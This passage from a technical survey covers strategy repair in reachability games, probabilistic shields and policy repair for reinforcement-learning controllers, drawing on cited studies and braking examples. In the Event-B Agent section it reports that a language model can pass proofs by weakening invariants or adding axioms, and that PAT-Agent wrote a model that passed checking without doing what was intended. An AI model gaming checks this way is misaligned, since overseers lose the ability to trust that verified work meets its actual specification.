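None of these methods guarantees the smallest possible repair. Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli (2024), in *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games*, make this the goal. A strategy here is a policy for a game, and the distance between two strategies is the number of states in which they choose differently:

dist(σ, σ′) = |{v : σ(v) ≠ σ′(v)}|.

The task is to find a winning strategy as close as possible to the given one. The original strategy may have other valuable properties, such as low cost, that took a lot of computation to achieve. Gaillard and colleagues assume, without proof, that a small change will preserve at least some of these properties.

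Gaillard and colleagues study reachability games, in which the controller has to reach a target whatever the environment does. A strategy can fail by cycling forever. Finding the smallest set of changes that repairs it is hard because a change at any one of several states may break a cycle, and a single change may break many cycles at once. They prove that deciding whether k changes are enough is NP-complete. Their proof reduces vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph, to this problem. They build a game with one cycle for each edge, where changing the strategy at a vertex breaks the cycles of all edges that meet there. The smallest set of changes then corresponds to the smallest vertex cover.

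*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) proves the same result from a different graph problem, that of finding the fewest vertices whose removal leaves no cycles. The paper also considers a second distance, the largest number of changed decisions on any single run. By this measure, the repaired braking policy is at distance 1 from the original, since no run includes more than one of the two changes. Parreaux and colleagues show that a program can find the closest winning strategy by this measure in polynomial time if the runs of the losing strategy contain no cycles.

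These hardness results concern controllers that must reach a target. Finding the smallest repair is easier for safety if the policy must be safe from every winning state. An entry then needs changing exactly when the shield from the previous section would block its action, regardless of the other entries. The minimum number of changes is therefore the number of blocked entries, which is three in the braking example: (3,1), (3,2) and (2,2).

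For reachability, Gaillard and colleagues give an exact algorithm that starts from the states where the current strategy already wins. It picks a state from which the controller could step into this set but currently doesn't, then compares changing the strategy there with keeping the old choice and making the changes elsewhere. Each option leads to further choices of the same kind, so the running time can grow exponentially. A faster, greedy version always makes the change, each time picking the one that makes the most other states winning. It returns a correct strategy but may make more changes than necessary.

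In *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation*, Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues (2026) shrink the game before solving it. Changing the strategy in one state u often makes a group of other states winning, because the old strategy already leads from them to u. If a solution makes several changes within the group, the single change at u can replace them all, so the algorithm can merge the group into one state. They prove that a closest winning strategy in the smaller game translates back into a closest winning strategy in the original.

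Merging also exposes states in which the old choice cannot be part of any winning strategy. A change is unavoidable there, so the exact algorithm doesn't have to explore the alternative. The experiments used random games and games built from vertex cover problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per game. Accuracy is the smallest possible number of changes divided by the number the fast heuristic made:

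| Games | Measured | Original game | Merged game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse random, 3,000 states | Time of exact algorithm | 317 s | 57 s |
| Vertex cover, sparse graphs with 1,000 vertices | Time of heuristic | 86 s | 10.9 s |
| Vertex cover, sparse graphs with 1,000 vertices | Accuracy of heuristic | 0.849 | 0.999 |
| Vertex cover, dense graphs with 70 vertices | Accuracy of heuristic | 0.74 | 0.86 |

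Merging speeds up the search, but the problem remains hard. Even with merging, the exact algorithm took 155 seconds on the dense graphs with 70 vertices and reached the time limit on larger ones.

### Language models as proposers of repairs

A language model can propose the changes in a repair loop, because the verifier doesn't depend on where they come from. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind. Event-B is a formal notation in which a model consists of variables, invariants and events. Each event has guards, which are conditions for it to happen, and actions that change the variables. The language model writes an Event-B model from requirements in ordinary language, starting with a simple version and adding detail in steps.

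After each step, a model checker looks for violated invariants within certain bounds, and the language model uses any counterexample to correct the Event-B model. Theorem provers then try to prove statements called proof obligations, such as "this event preserves this invariant". These proofs cover all executions, including those outside the model checker's bounds. If a proof fails, the language model picks a change from a fixed library, such as strengthening a guard or adding a step to the proof. The system accepts a series of changes only if the provers can then prove the obligation. After every change to the Event-B model, the system reruns all earlier proofs in case the change has invalidated one.

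One repair concerned a program that searches a list for its smallest value, with i marking the current position. A proof failed because an event could in principle happen at i = 0, though i is never 0 when the program runs. The language model added the guard 1 ≤ i, and the proof succeeded. Strengthening a guard has the same effect as deleting transitions, so it carries the same risk if the event describes the environment.

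Wang and colleagues tested the system on 27 algorithms and real-world systems, with an average of 182 proof obligations each. They compared it with three other methods, all using a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. A requirement counted as fulfilled if the Event-B model included it and the provers had proved every obligation connected with it.

| Method | Obligations proved | Requirements fulfilled |
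|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with automatic provers | 89.2% | 69.0% |
| Cursor, a general coding agent | 90.1% | 68.9% |
| PAT-Agent, which repairs from model-checking results only | 95.6% | 75.8% |
| Event-B Agent | 97.9% | 93.8% |

Event-B Agent needed 74 minutes per system on average. Much of its advantage comes from its stepwise development and repair rules. When Wang and colleagues removed both but still gave the language model the results from the checker and provers, it fulfilled only 77.0% of the requirements. The percentages for fulfilled requirements are somewhat uncertain because they depend on requirements proved in an early version still holding in later, more detailed ones, and the provers confirmed only 92.6% of the obligations that link these versions.

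A proved obligation is as trustworthy as the prover, even if the language model is unreliable. But the proof guarantees only the statement that was proved, and Event-B Agent may change that statement. Its permitted repairs include rewriting invariants and adding axioms, which are assumptions that need no proof. A controller could therefore pass because the rule became weaker or an assumption about the environment became stronger. To repair only the controller, a designer would have to keep the specification and the environment model unchanged and let the language model change only the policy.

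A model can also pass the check without doing what was intended. In the list example, PAT-Agent wrote an Event-B model that could finish only if the smallest value was 3. This model passed the model checker because it never finished with a wrong answer.

Repair therefore remains sound when a language model proposes the changes, provided that the rule and the environment model stay fixed and the check covers every run. Termination and completeness are not guaranteed, however, because a language model may repeat a faulty policy or never propose one that works. Event-B Agent stops after a set number of attempts, but reaching that limit does not show that no repair exists. By contrast, a SAT solver that finds no solution has proved that no repair exists among the changes it was allowed to make.

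A designer can restore both guarantees by limiting the search to a finite set of policies, excluding each one that fails and continuing until none are left. This is feasible for the 531,441 policies of the braking example, but 100 states and three actions give about 5 × 10^47 policies, far too many to try one by one. The loop that forbids single actions would still need at most 300 repairs, because each counterexample identifies an action to rule out in every remaining policy.

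## What changes when a small probability of failure is allowed?

A shield that rules out every possible crash can leave a car unable to drive, as it did on the icy road where braking could fail at any step. A *probabilistic safety specification* limits the risk instead:

Pr(the run ever reaches a bad state) ≤ p.

The designer chooses a bound p, for example 0.05, on the probability of failure over the whole run from the start state. Setting p = 0 restores the absolute requirement of the earlier sections. For a rule that needs memory, the bad states are the error states of the product with the safety automaton.

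The exact probabilities in the MDP now matter. Let V(x) be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state x. It is 1 in a bad state, and elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

V(x) = min over actions a of Σ P(x, a, x′) · V(x′), summed over the next states x′.

Suppose that braking fails with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of earlier steps, and that the speed then stays the same. The braking example has these values of V:

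| Distance | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| d = 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.109 |
| d = 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| d = 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The winning region consists of the states where V, the lowest achievable risk of failure, is 0. A car that accelerates from (4,0) leaves this region and reaches (3,1), where V is 0.001. A risk bound of 0.05 still allows the car to accelerate.

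### δ-shields and accumulated risk

A simple way to build a shield for such a specification is to compare each action with the safest one available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) does this with *δ-shields*. Let Q(x, a) be the risk of taking action a in state x and then acting as safely as possible, which is Σ P(x, a, x′) · V(x′). In the form given by Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the shield allows a if

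δ · Q(x, a) ≤ V(x).

The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and blocks nothing when δ = 0. When δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest achievable risk. The risk values fit in a lookup table, so a designer can change δ while the system runs. The shield always allows the safest policy, but it can also allow riskier policies that exceed the bound.

An example from Heck and colleagues has three stages. In each of the first two, the controller chooses between a careful action that never fails and one that fails with probability 0.1. The third stage has only one action, which also fails with probability 0.1. The overall probability of failure may be at most 0.2.

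| Risky actions chosen | Probability of failure over the whole run |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| one, in either stage | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| both | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.271 |

At the first stage, V is 0.1 and the risky action has Q = 0.19, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. The second stage has the same values, so the shield allows the risky action again. A policy that takes the risky action at both stages has a total failure probability of 0.271. Each check assumes that the controller will be careful from then on, and neither counts the risk already taken.

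Choosing a stricter δ does not solve the problem in general. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield allows choices that no safe policy could make.

The comparison by ratio is also too strict where V is 0. A car at (4,0) can stay parked without risk, so a δ-shield blocks acceleration for every δ above 0, and the car is stuck again. An additive version, which limits the difference between Q and V, avoids this but still lets small risks accumulate. If each of 100 steps carries a 0.01 probability of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63.

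Researchers still use shields that ignore past risk because they are easier to compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that allows an action if some continuation is safe enough over the next h steps. Its guarantee does not rule out reaching a state where no continuation is safe enough. In such a state, the shield allows only actions nearly as safe as the safest one.

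### No shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

In the three-stage example, a shield that records the first risky action can block the second. However, Heck and colleagues prove that such memory is not enough in general.

In the counterexample, the system moves to a left or a right state with probability 0.5 each. Both states offer a harmless action and a fatal one that always leads to the bad state. The bound on the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.5.

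| Choice in the left state | Choice in the right state | Total risk | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| fatal | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

When a run reaches the left state and the policy picks the fatal action, a shield that blocks the action also alters the policy in the second row, which is safe. A maximally permissive shield must therefore let the action through, and by the same reasoning it must let the fatal action through in the right state. The policy in the last row then passes unchanged, and the system is certain to fail.

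The shield in this proof can use the entire history of the run, including the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions. But each run follows only one branch, and whether the fatal action on the left is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done on the right. More memory or computing time cannot provide that information. Heck and colleagues show that for every bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states and no cycles in which no shield has both properties. With a bound of 0, the conflict disappears because a fatal action on either branch is unacceptable regardless of what the policy does on the other.

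### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can make an assumption about the branches it does not see. The *optimistic* shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk that the policy has taken on the current run:

extra risk = Σ Pr(reaching step k) · (Q(x_k, a_k) − V(x_k)).

The shield allows the policy's choice as long as this sum is at most p − V(x₀), where x₀ is the start state. Once a choice would push the sum over that limit, the shield allows only the safest actions from then on. In the three-stage example, the limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action adds 0.09 to the sum. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the limit, so the shield blocks it.

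The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the unseen branches. It starts from the highest risk that any policy could produce and allows only the safest actions until the current run has been careful enough to bring that worst case within the bound. For a policy that always wants the risky or fatal action, the two shields have these effects:

| Shield | Three stages, bound 0.2 | Left and right states, bound 0.5 |
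|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | blocks the second risky action, total 0.19 | blocks nothing, total 1 |
| Pessimistic | blocks the first risky action, total 0.19 | blocks both fatal actions, total 0 |

Both shields work in the first example because a run that has not failed can continue in only one way, so there are no unseen branches to make assumptions about. In the second example, the fatal action on either side adds exactly 0.5 to the extra risk, so the optimistic shield accepts it on both sides.

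The optimistic shield never alters a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices on any single run could have come from some safe policy. The pessimistic shield gives a stronger guarantee, keeping every policy within the allowed probability of failure. It intervenes only when some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far, but in many systems that is almost always the case. Both shields need little computation at runtime because they only keep a running total.

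### Saturated shields

In the example with two branches, a designer can do better than the pessimistic shield by deciding in advance where to allow the risk. The shield could permit the fatal action on the left and block it on the right, or the reverse. It could also let the policy choose the fatal action with probability up to c on the left and up to 1 − c on the right, for any c between 0 and 1. The total risk is then at most 0.5c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.5.

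Heck and colleagues call a shield *saturated* if it is safe and cannot allow another policy without becoming unsafe. An MDP can have infinitely many saturated shields, and none is strictly more permissive than another, so a designer has to choose which policies matter. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but for MDPs with cycles the proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for constructing one.

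In practice, the *offline* construction approaches a saturated shield step by step. It starts from a shield that permits only the safest actions and goes through a log of the policy's past behaviour. For each choice in the log, it tentatively allows that choice after the same history and computes the risk of the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit. It keeps the choice if this risk is within the bound and discards it otherwise. The order of the log matters, because unimportant choices that come early can use up the risk that a more useful choice would need later.

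The *online* construction needs no log. It blocks a new choice the first time the policy makes it, tests it after the episode, and may allow it from the next episode on. The delay is necessary because a shield that could approve choices immediately would approve the fatal action in the left state on runs that go left and in the right state on runs that go right. Each update would be safe by itself, but the system would fail on every run.

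Heck and colleagues tested the shields on two drone delivery tasks, a slippery corridor with a pit, and a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out. They combined each with three kinds of policy and three bounds. These are results for a greedy policy trained for reward alone. Each cell under a shield gives the probability of failure and the share of the policy's actions that the shield allowed:

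| Task and bound | Risk without a shield | Absolute shield | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% |
| Battery, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% |
| Drone, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Larger drone task, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

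In many of the tests, the additive δ-shield acted either like no shield or like the absolute one. But on the larger drone task it stayed within the bound and was more permissive than the constructed shields, so a heuristic can do well when its threshold happens to suit the system. The pessimistic shield was hardly more permissive than the absolute one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

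The constructed shields work best for policies that repeat their behaviour. In the smaller drone task, the offline shield with a bound of 0.2 allowed 72% of a random policy's actions, no more than the absolute shield did. A version that ignored the history allowed 81%, probably because it could apply what it learned about a state regardless of how the drone reached it. For the greedy policy in the same task, ignoring the history cut the share of allowed actions from 66% to 24%.

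The computational overhead was modest. The largest model had about 87,000 states, and even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second. All the guarantees depend on the designer knowing every transition probability exactly.

### Repairing a policy that exceeds the bound

A repair program can inspect the whole policy, including its choices on branches that a particular run never takes. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*, in which each state has a single probability distribution over next states. If π(a | x) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state x, the chain moves from x to x′ with probability Σₐ π(a | x) · P(x, a, x′). The risk R(x) is 1 in a bad state and 0 in a state that cannot lead to one. In every other state, it is the average of R over the next states, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one linear equation per state,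 and solving these equations gives the exact risk over the whole run.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) verifies trained policies that choose actions at random. The method combines the policy with the MDP and passes the result to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. It works with any learning algorithm as long as the next state depends only on the current state and action.

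On ice, the braking policy repaired in the previous section crashes with probability 0.1 from (4,0), because it drives through (3,1) and (2,1) and brakes only at (1,1). Under a bound of 0.05, it needs another repair. Braking at (2,1) allows a second attempt if the first fails and lowers the crash probability to 0.01.

A policy that randomizes can be repaired more gently. Suppose it chooses once between a risky action that fails with probability 0.2 and a safe one that fails with probability 0.01, and picks the risky action with probability q. The bound of 0.05 requires

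0.2q + 0.01(1 − q) ≤ 0.05,

so q can be at most 0.04/0.19, or about 0.21. A policy with q = 0.5 has a risk of 0.105, and the repair lowers q to 0.21 without giving up the risky action entirely.

If every run includes two such choices with the same q, the risk becomes 1 − (0.99 − 0.19q)², and q can be at most about 0.08. If the two probabilities can differ, the designer could instead use the risky action with probability 0.16 at one choice and never at the other. Many repairs are possible, so the designer needs a cost function to choose among them.

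Repair that allows a small probability of failure is a case of *parametric model repair*. *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert et al., 2019) traces the problem to work from 2011. Given a Markov chain that violates a probabilistic specification, the task is to find another that satisfies it and differs only in its transition probabilities. A program expresses the probability of failure as a function of the adjustable transition probabilities. Finding the smallest repair is then a nonlinear optimization problem, which researchers have simplified by solving a series of convex problems or by working on an abstraction.

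For a controller, the program must adjust only the policy's probabilities and leave the failure rates alone, since those belong to the environment.

The original form of model repair keeps every transition, so it can make an action rare but cannot remove it. Češka and colleagues make removal possible by leaving holes in the model, each with a finite list of options, and searching the resulting family of Markov chains. Deciding whether some member of the family satisfies the specification is NP-complete.

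### Counterexamples made of many runs

In the icy braking example, the single run that ends in a crash has a probability of 0.1, which exceeds the bound of 0.05, so that run is enough to prove a violation. Usually more than one run is needed. In the three-stage example, a policy that takes both risky actions fails through three runs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. No two of them add up to more than the bound of 0.2, so all three are needed to prove a violation.

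In such a counterexample, replacing either risky action with the careful one repairs the policy. Each risky action therefore also belongs to a safe policy, and neither is faulty on its own. The repair loop of the previous section could permanently forbid an action because no safe policy needed it. Here, forbidding the first risky action might discard the repair with the higher return, so the program should rule out only the combination of the two.

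Češka and colleagues use a fragment of the Markov chain as the counterexample, made up of some of the states and their outgoing transitions, chosen so that the runs inside it already break the bound. Every other chain in the family that contains this fragment must fail too, so a solver excludes them all at once. Because the family is finite, the loop ends either with a correct chain or with proof that the family contains none.

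Another search starts with the whole family and treats it as one abstract MDP. If the lowest risk in this MDP exceeds the bound, no member can be a repair. If the highest risk is within the bound, every member is a repair. Otherwise, the search splits the family and checks the parts separately.

*Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, 2017) applies probabilistic repair to learned policies. It uses probabilistic model checking to bound the risk that a policy will damage the agent or its surroundings, and then to change the policy until it meets a stated bound. The paper compares several ways of making the change on an artificial domain with adjustable parameters, and reports that its method was more effective than comparable ones. An artificial domain makes it easy to vary the difficulty, but the results are weak evidence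 about how well the repairs would work on a real robot.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply to repair

A repair has to make one policy safe, while the theorem concerns a shield that must leave every safe policy unchanged. If the given policy picks the fatal action on both the left and the right, the verifier computes a risk of 1, and the repair program changes one of the two choices, which lowers the risk to exactly 0.5. If the policy picks the fatal action on only one side, the verifier computes a risk of 0.5 and the program leaves the policy unchanged. The program can distinguish these cases because it reads the policy's choice on each side.

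Offline repair, like the design of a saturated shield, requires choosing which fatal action to remove, but it allows the returns of the two repaired policies to be compared first. The result holds only for the policy that the verifier checked, so a policy that keeps learning needs a new check after every change.

### When the probabilities are unknown

All these calculations rely on transition probabilities, which a designer often has to estimate from data. If an action has caused no failure in 100 trials, its observed failure rate is 0, but a standard 95% confidence interval for its failure probability extends to about 0.036. The 100 trials are therefore not enough to show that the action meets a bound of 0.01.

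In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield from such intervals. They sample every action in every state and use a *robust MDP*, which has a set of possible probabilities for each transition instead of a single value. They design the shield for the worst values in these sets. The sets contain the true probabilities with a confidence chosen in advance, and if they do, every policy that follows the shield meets the bound.

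The shield is also provably optimal for the robust MDP, in the sense that it admits every safe policy. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the policy must submit more than an action. For each possible next state, it must also submit a *violation budget*, which is the risk it may take from that state. The shield checks that the expected budget after the step, under the worst-case transition probabilities, does not exceed the current budget, and that no state receives a budget below its lowest achievable risk.

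In the example with two branches, the policy starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left state and 0 to the right, which permits the fatal action only on the left, or the reverse, but it cannot assign 1 to both. The policy therefore has to specify its plan for both branches before one is selected at random, and an ordinary shield lacks this information.

The experiments covered media streaming, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game, each in two variants, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small or moderate sample sizes, shields built from the obvious estimates often exceeded the bound on failure probability. The robust shields stayed within the bound but yielded less reward until more data was available, and in one Pac-Man variant the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build a shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few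 to confirm a small failure probability, so the guarantee depends on the proof.

Data can never show that an unobserved transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability.

A program cannot choose to sample every action if its only data is a fixed record of past behaviour. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from such a record and apply it while a program improves on the policy that produced the data. The shield allows an action if the worst-case risk from that point on is below a threshold θ. With high confidence, every allowed action also meets the threshold under the true probabilities.

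This guarantee applies to single actions and ignores past risk. With θ = 0.2, both risky actions in the three-stage example would pass because each has a risk of 0.19 from its own stage onward, but the total risk would again be 0.271.

Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. Shielding helped most when data was scarce. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average performance of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, at every dataset size. In a frozen-lake crossing game, shielded policies trained on small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies didn't reach it either, and they also took unsafe actions.

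A third approach needs no model of the environment. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a shield, ProSh, that limits the expected total cost of a run. This expectation equals the probability of failure if a violation has cost 1 and ends the run, nothing else has a cost, and costs are not discounted.

ProSh uses a *critic*, a neural network that learns to estimate the lowest future cost after each action. If the policy's choice would exceed the remaining budget, the shield shifts probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost until the expected cost is within the budget. If a risky action has an estimated cost of 0.2, a safe one has 0.01, and the budget is 0.05, the shield would reduce the risky action's probability to about 0.21, the same value that repair gave earlier.

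How well this works depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates. Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and let γ be the factor that discounts the cost at each further step. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost exceeds the initial budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, this bound allows an excess of 20, twice the cost limit of 10 used in most of their experiments. Measuring Δ would require knowing the true lowest costs, which the critic can only estimate. They also prove that the best safe policy can still be achieved with the shield, but only in environments without randomness.

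In six simulated robot tasks, ProSh did better than this worst case. It stayed under the cost limit throughout training in two tasks and after a few steps in two more. In the other two, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, ProSh's average cost was below the limit, but some runs exceeded it.

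## Do shielding and repair give the same guarantee on a finite model?

On a finite model, shielding and repair give the same guarantee for runs from the starting states that the verifier checked, because a designer can convert any shield into a repair, and a shield has nothing to correct in a correctly repaired policy. This argument is original to this report, although its steps rest on published definitions and theorems. It assumes that the specification allows no probability of failure and that the controller observes the full state.

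### From a shield to a repair

Let π be a faulty policy and A(x) the set of actions that the shield allows in state x. A shield placed after the policy makes the pair behave like a single policy π′:

π′(x) = π(x) if π(x) is in A(x), and otherwise a fixed action from A(x).

A program can compute π′(x) for every winning state in advance and store the results in a table. The table is an ordinary policy, and by the shield's correctness proof it satisfies the specification from every winning state, so the designer can then remove the shield. Heck and colleagues likewise define a shield's effect as a function that turns one policy into another. Bloem and colleagues combine a circuit and its shield into one finite-state machine, whose states are pairs of a circuit state and a shield state.

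In the braking example, π′ differs from the faulty policy at (3,1), (3,2) and (2,2). At (3,1) the shield can safely substitute either braking or keeping the speed. If it keeps the speed, a car from (4,0) comes to rest at (1,0) after four steps. If it brakes, the car stops at (3,0), accelerates again and needs five steps. A repair program can compare such options by simulating the rest of the run, whereas a shield's designer usually picks the substitute without knowing the policy.

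A policy that chooses at random works the same way. The shield of Heck and colleagues removes the unsafe actions and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a policy at (3,1) accelerates with probability 0.5, keeps its speed with 0.3 and brakes with 0.2. If accelerating is unsafe there, the combined policy keeps its speed with probability 0.6 and brakes with 0.4.

The conversion can add memory to the policy. A water-tank policy based only on the water level has to open the valve at some levels and close it at others, because a valve that never moves can let the tank overflow or run dry. When the water rises from a level where the policy opens the valve to one where the policy closes it, the rise is 1 or 2 litres. An outflow of 1 litre a second can reverse this within two seconds, and the policy then reopens the valve before the required three seconds are over. So no policy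 based on the level alone satisfies the specification. A shield still makes the tank safe because it tracks how long the valve has kept its setting. The converted policy has to track this too, so its table has 600 entries instead of 100. A repair program that may change only the original 100 entries would correctly report that no repair exists.

### From a repair to a shield

Suppose a verifier has proved a policy safe on every run from the starting states. Let x be a state on one of these runs, and let a be the policy's action in x.

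1. If the policy carries on from x, no violation ever follows. Some choice of actions therefore avoids a violation from x, which puts x in the winning region W.
2. Every state that can follow x after action a also lies on a run of the policy, so it is in W for the same reason.
3. Hence Post(x, a) ⊆ W, which is the condition for the shield to allow a.

A maximally permissive shield built from the same model therefore never alters a verified policy while the environment follows that model. Heck and colleagues state the corresponding theorem that, with a failure bound of 0, the classical shield is safe and allows every safe policy. With a bound strictly between 0 and 1, this half of the argument fails because no shield can in general be both safe and maximally permissive.

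The repair loop also computes part of the shield as it runs, because both rule out actions for the same reason. In the 11 winning states of the braking example, the shield blocks nine state-action pairs. The repair loop ruled out three of them: accelerating at (3,1), accelerating at (3,2), and keeping the speed at (3,2). It never examined the other six because no counterexample required it.

### States outside the verified runs

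The guarantees differ in states that the verifier never visited. The policy repaired from the starting states (4,0) and (3,2) still keeps its speed at (2,2), which would cause a crash on the next step. In the model, no sequence of actions leads from either starting state to (2,2), so the verifier correctly accepted the policy.

A disturbance could still put the car at (2,2), for example if the throttle at (4,0) raises the speed by 2 instead of 1. The repaired policy would then drive the car into the wall. A shield that looks up the current state would allow only braking, so the car would move to (1,1), brake again and stop at (1,0).

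This only works if the shield covers (2,2) and its response there does not depend on how the car got there. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues ensures neither. It allows designers to save space by deleting shield states that are unreachable from the start, and (2,2) is one of them. Even if the designer keeps the state, the jump from (4,0) to (2,2) contradicts the abstraction, so the shield enters the paradise state and stops blocking anything. The car then crashes as it would without a shield. The classical shield, as Heck and colleagues present it, depends only on the current state, so storing it as a table over all states gives the protection. For a rule that needs memory, the table must also cover every state of the safety automaton.

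Even a complete table helps only if the disturbance leaves the car in a winning state and the environment follows the model afterwards. At (3,0), the shield allows acceleration because it should take the car to (2,1). The same throttle fault would instead take the car to (1,2), where no action can save it.

Repair can provide the same protection if the verifier starts from all 11 winning states, since the loop then also corrects (2,2). The protection therefore depends on which states the designer includes in the computation, and a shield computed for the whole model includes them all by default.

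*Non-Intrusive Repair of Reactive Programs*, by Harel, Katz and colleagues, supports this point because its method combines features of shields and repair. The programs it repairs consist of threads that can request and block events, such as adding hot water to a tank. At each step, the program executes an event that some thread requests and none blocks. A model checker searches for runs that violate the specification. For each one, the method adds a small thread that waits for the same sequence of events and then blocks the last event that the program controls. The original code is unchanged, and the correction happens at runtime, as with a shield. But the model checker explores only states reachable from the initial state, so the added threads offer no protection at a state like (2,2).

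Blocking an event is useful only if another thread requests an alternative. The faulty braking policy proposes only one action in each state, so blocking it would deadlock the program. Harel and colleagues count deadlock as a violation too, because otherwise a program that blocks everything at the start would count as repaired.

### How much old behaviour survives

A designer also wants to keep what the policy already does well, and repair methods vary more than shields in how much of this they preserve. Von Essen and Jobstmann wrote in *Program Repair without Regret* (2013) that earlier repair methods gave little or no guarantee of preserving correct behaviour.

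One example is a crossing where each street has a light and a sensor for waiting cars. A light goes from red to yellow to green when its sensor detects a car. If both sensors detect a car while both lights are red, both lights turn green together, which the specification forbids. An earlier repair method could fix this by replacing the first light's condition with "false", which makes the crossing safe, but then the first street never gets a green light. A better repair holds the first light at red only when the second is also red and has a car waiting, which preserves every run that was already correct.

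Von Essen and Jobstmann call a repair *exact* if it satisfies the specification and keeps all correct runs of the original. In symbols, where L(M) is the set of runs of the original program M, L(φ) the runs that the specification permits and M′ the repaired program:

L(M) ∩ L(φ) ⊆ L(M′) ⊆ L(φ).

Exact repair is sometimes impossible. For example, a controller may open the water tank's valve at 94 litres. If enough water then drains, the run is correct, and an exact repair has to keep it. The repaired controller must therefore also open the valve at 94 litres, but then it cannot rule out reaching the limit. Any repair that guarantees safety has to give up these correct runs, as a shield does.

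Von Essen and Jobstmann therefore let the designer specify a smaller set of runs to preserve, such as those in which the original controller never opens the valve above 93 litres. Their algorithm either constructs a repair that keeps these runs or shows that no such repair exists. An ordinary shield does not let the designer choose which runs to preserve.

A repair procedure that tries to remove only the bad runs may also never terminate. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) compares removing one faulty run at a time with removing every run that reaches the same state. Removing one run at a time never finishes if a cycle produces infinitely many faulty runs. The other method can fix such a system but may also remove good runs. For example, suppose a braking policy chooses at random between waiting and accelerating at (4,0), and always accelerates at (3,1). It has a different crashing run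 for each possible waiting time. Forbidding acceleration at (3,1) removes all of these runs in one step, and it removes no good runs because every run that accelerates at (3,1) ends in a crash.

### Costs and maintenance

The classical shield adds little runtime overhead. In the experiments by Heck and colleagues, it handled between 2,200 and 2,900 queries per second, including the time for simulating the environment, and used 1.2 to 10.5 megabytes of extra memory. Precomputation took less than a second per model. These figures come from a Python prototype, so they are a poor guide to the speed of an optimized version.

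A repaired policy usually adds no work at runtime, and checking it may involve less of the model than computing a shield does. In the braking example, the last check visits six of the 12 states, while the shield computation goes through all of them. This can save a lot of time on a large model if the policy reaches only a small part of it, although the repair loop may have to check the policy many times.

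Shielding has an advantage over repair when the controller is retrained. If further training made the repaired braking policy accelerate at (2,1), a state it passes through on every run, the car would crash from both starting states and the earlier proof would no longer apply. A shield would block the new action without needing to be modified. Bloem and colleagues call a shield *generic* if it works for every design, or for every design that has certain properties already known to hold. They suggest that this could simplify certification, since an inspector would need to examine only the shield or the program that generates it. If the shield relies on known properties, however, someone has to check that retraining preserves them.

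| | Runtime shield | Counterexample-guided repair |
|---|---|---|
| States covered | all winning states, if stored as a table over the whole model | states reachable from the starting states checked |
| Access to the policy | only the actions it proposes | the verifier must analyse it and the repair program must change it |
| Computation before operation | one game over the whole model | repeated checks of the states the policy reaches |
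| Computation during operation | one lookup per step | usually none |
| Extra component that must keep working | the shield, with correct state information at every step | none |
| Effect of a wrong model | can allow unsafe actions or block harmless ones | can leave unsafe actions in place or change harmless ones |
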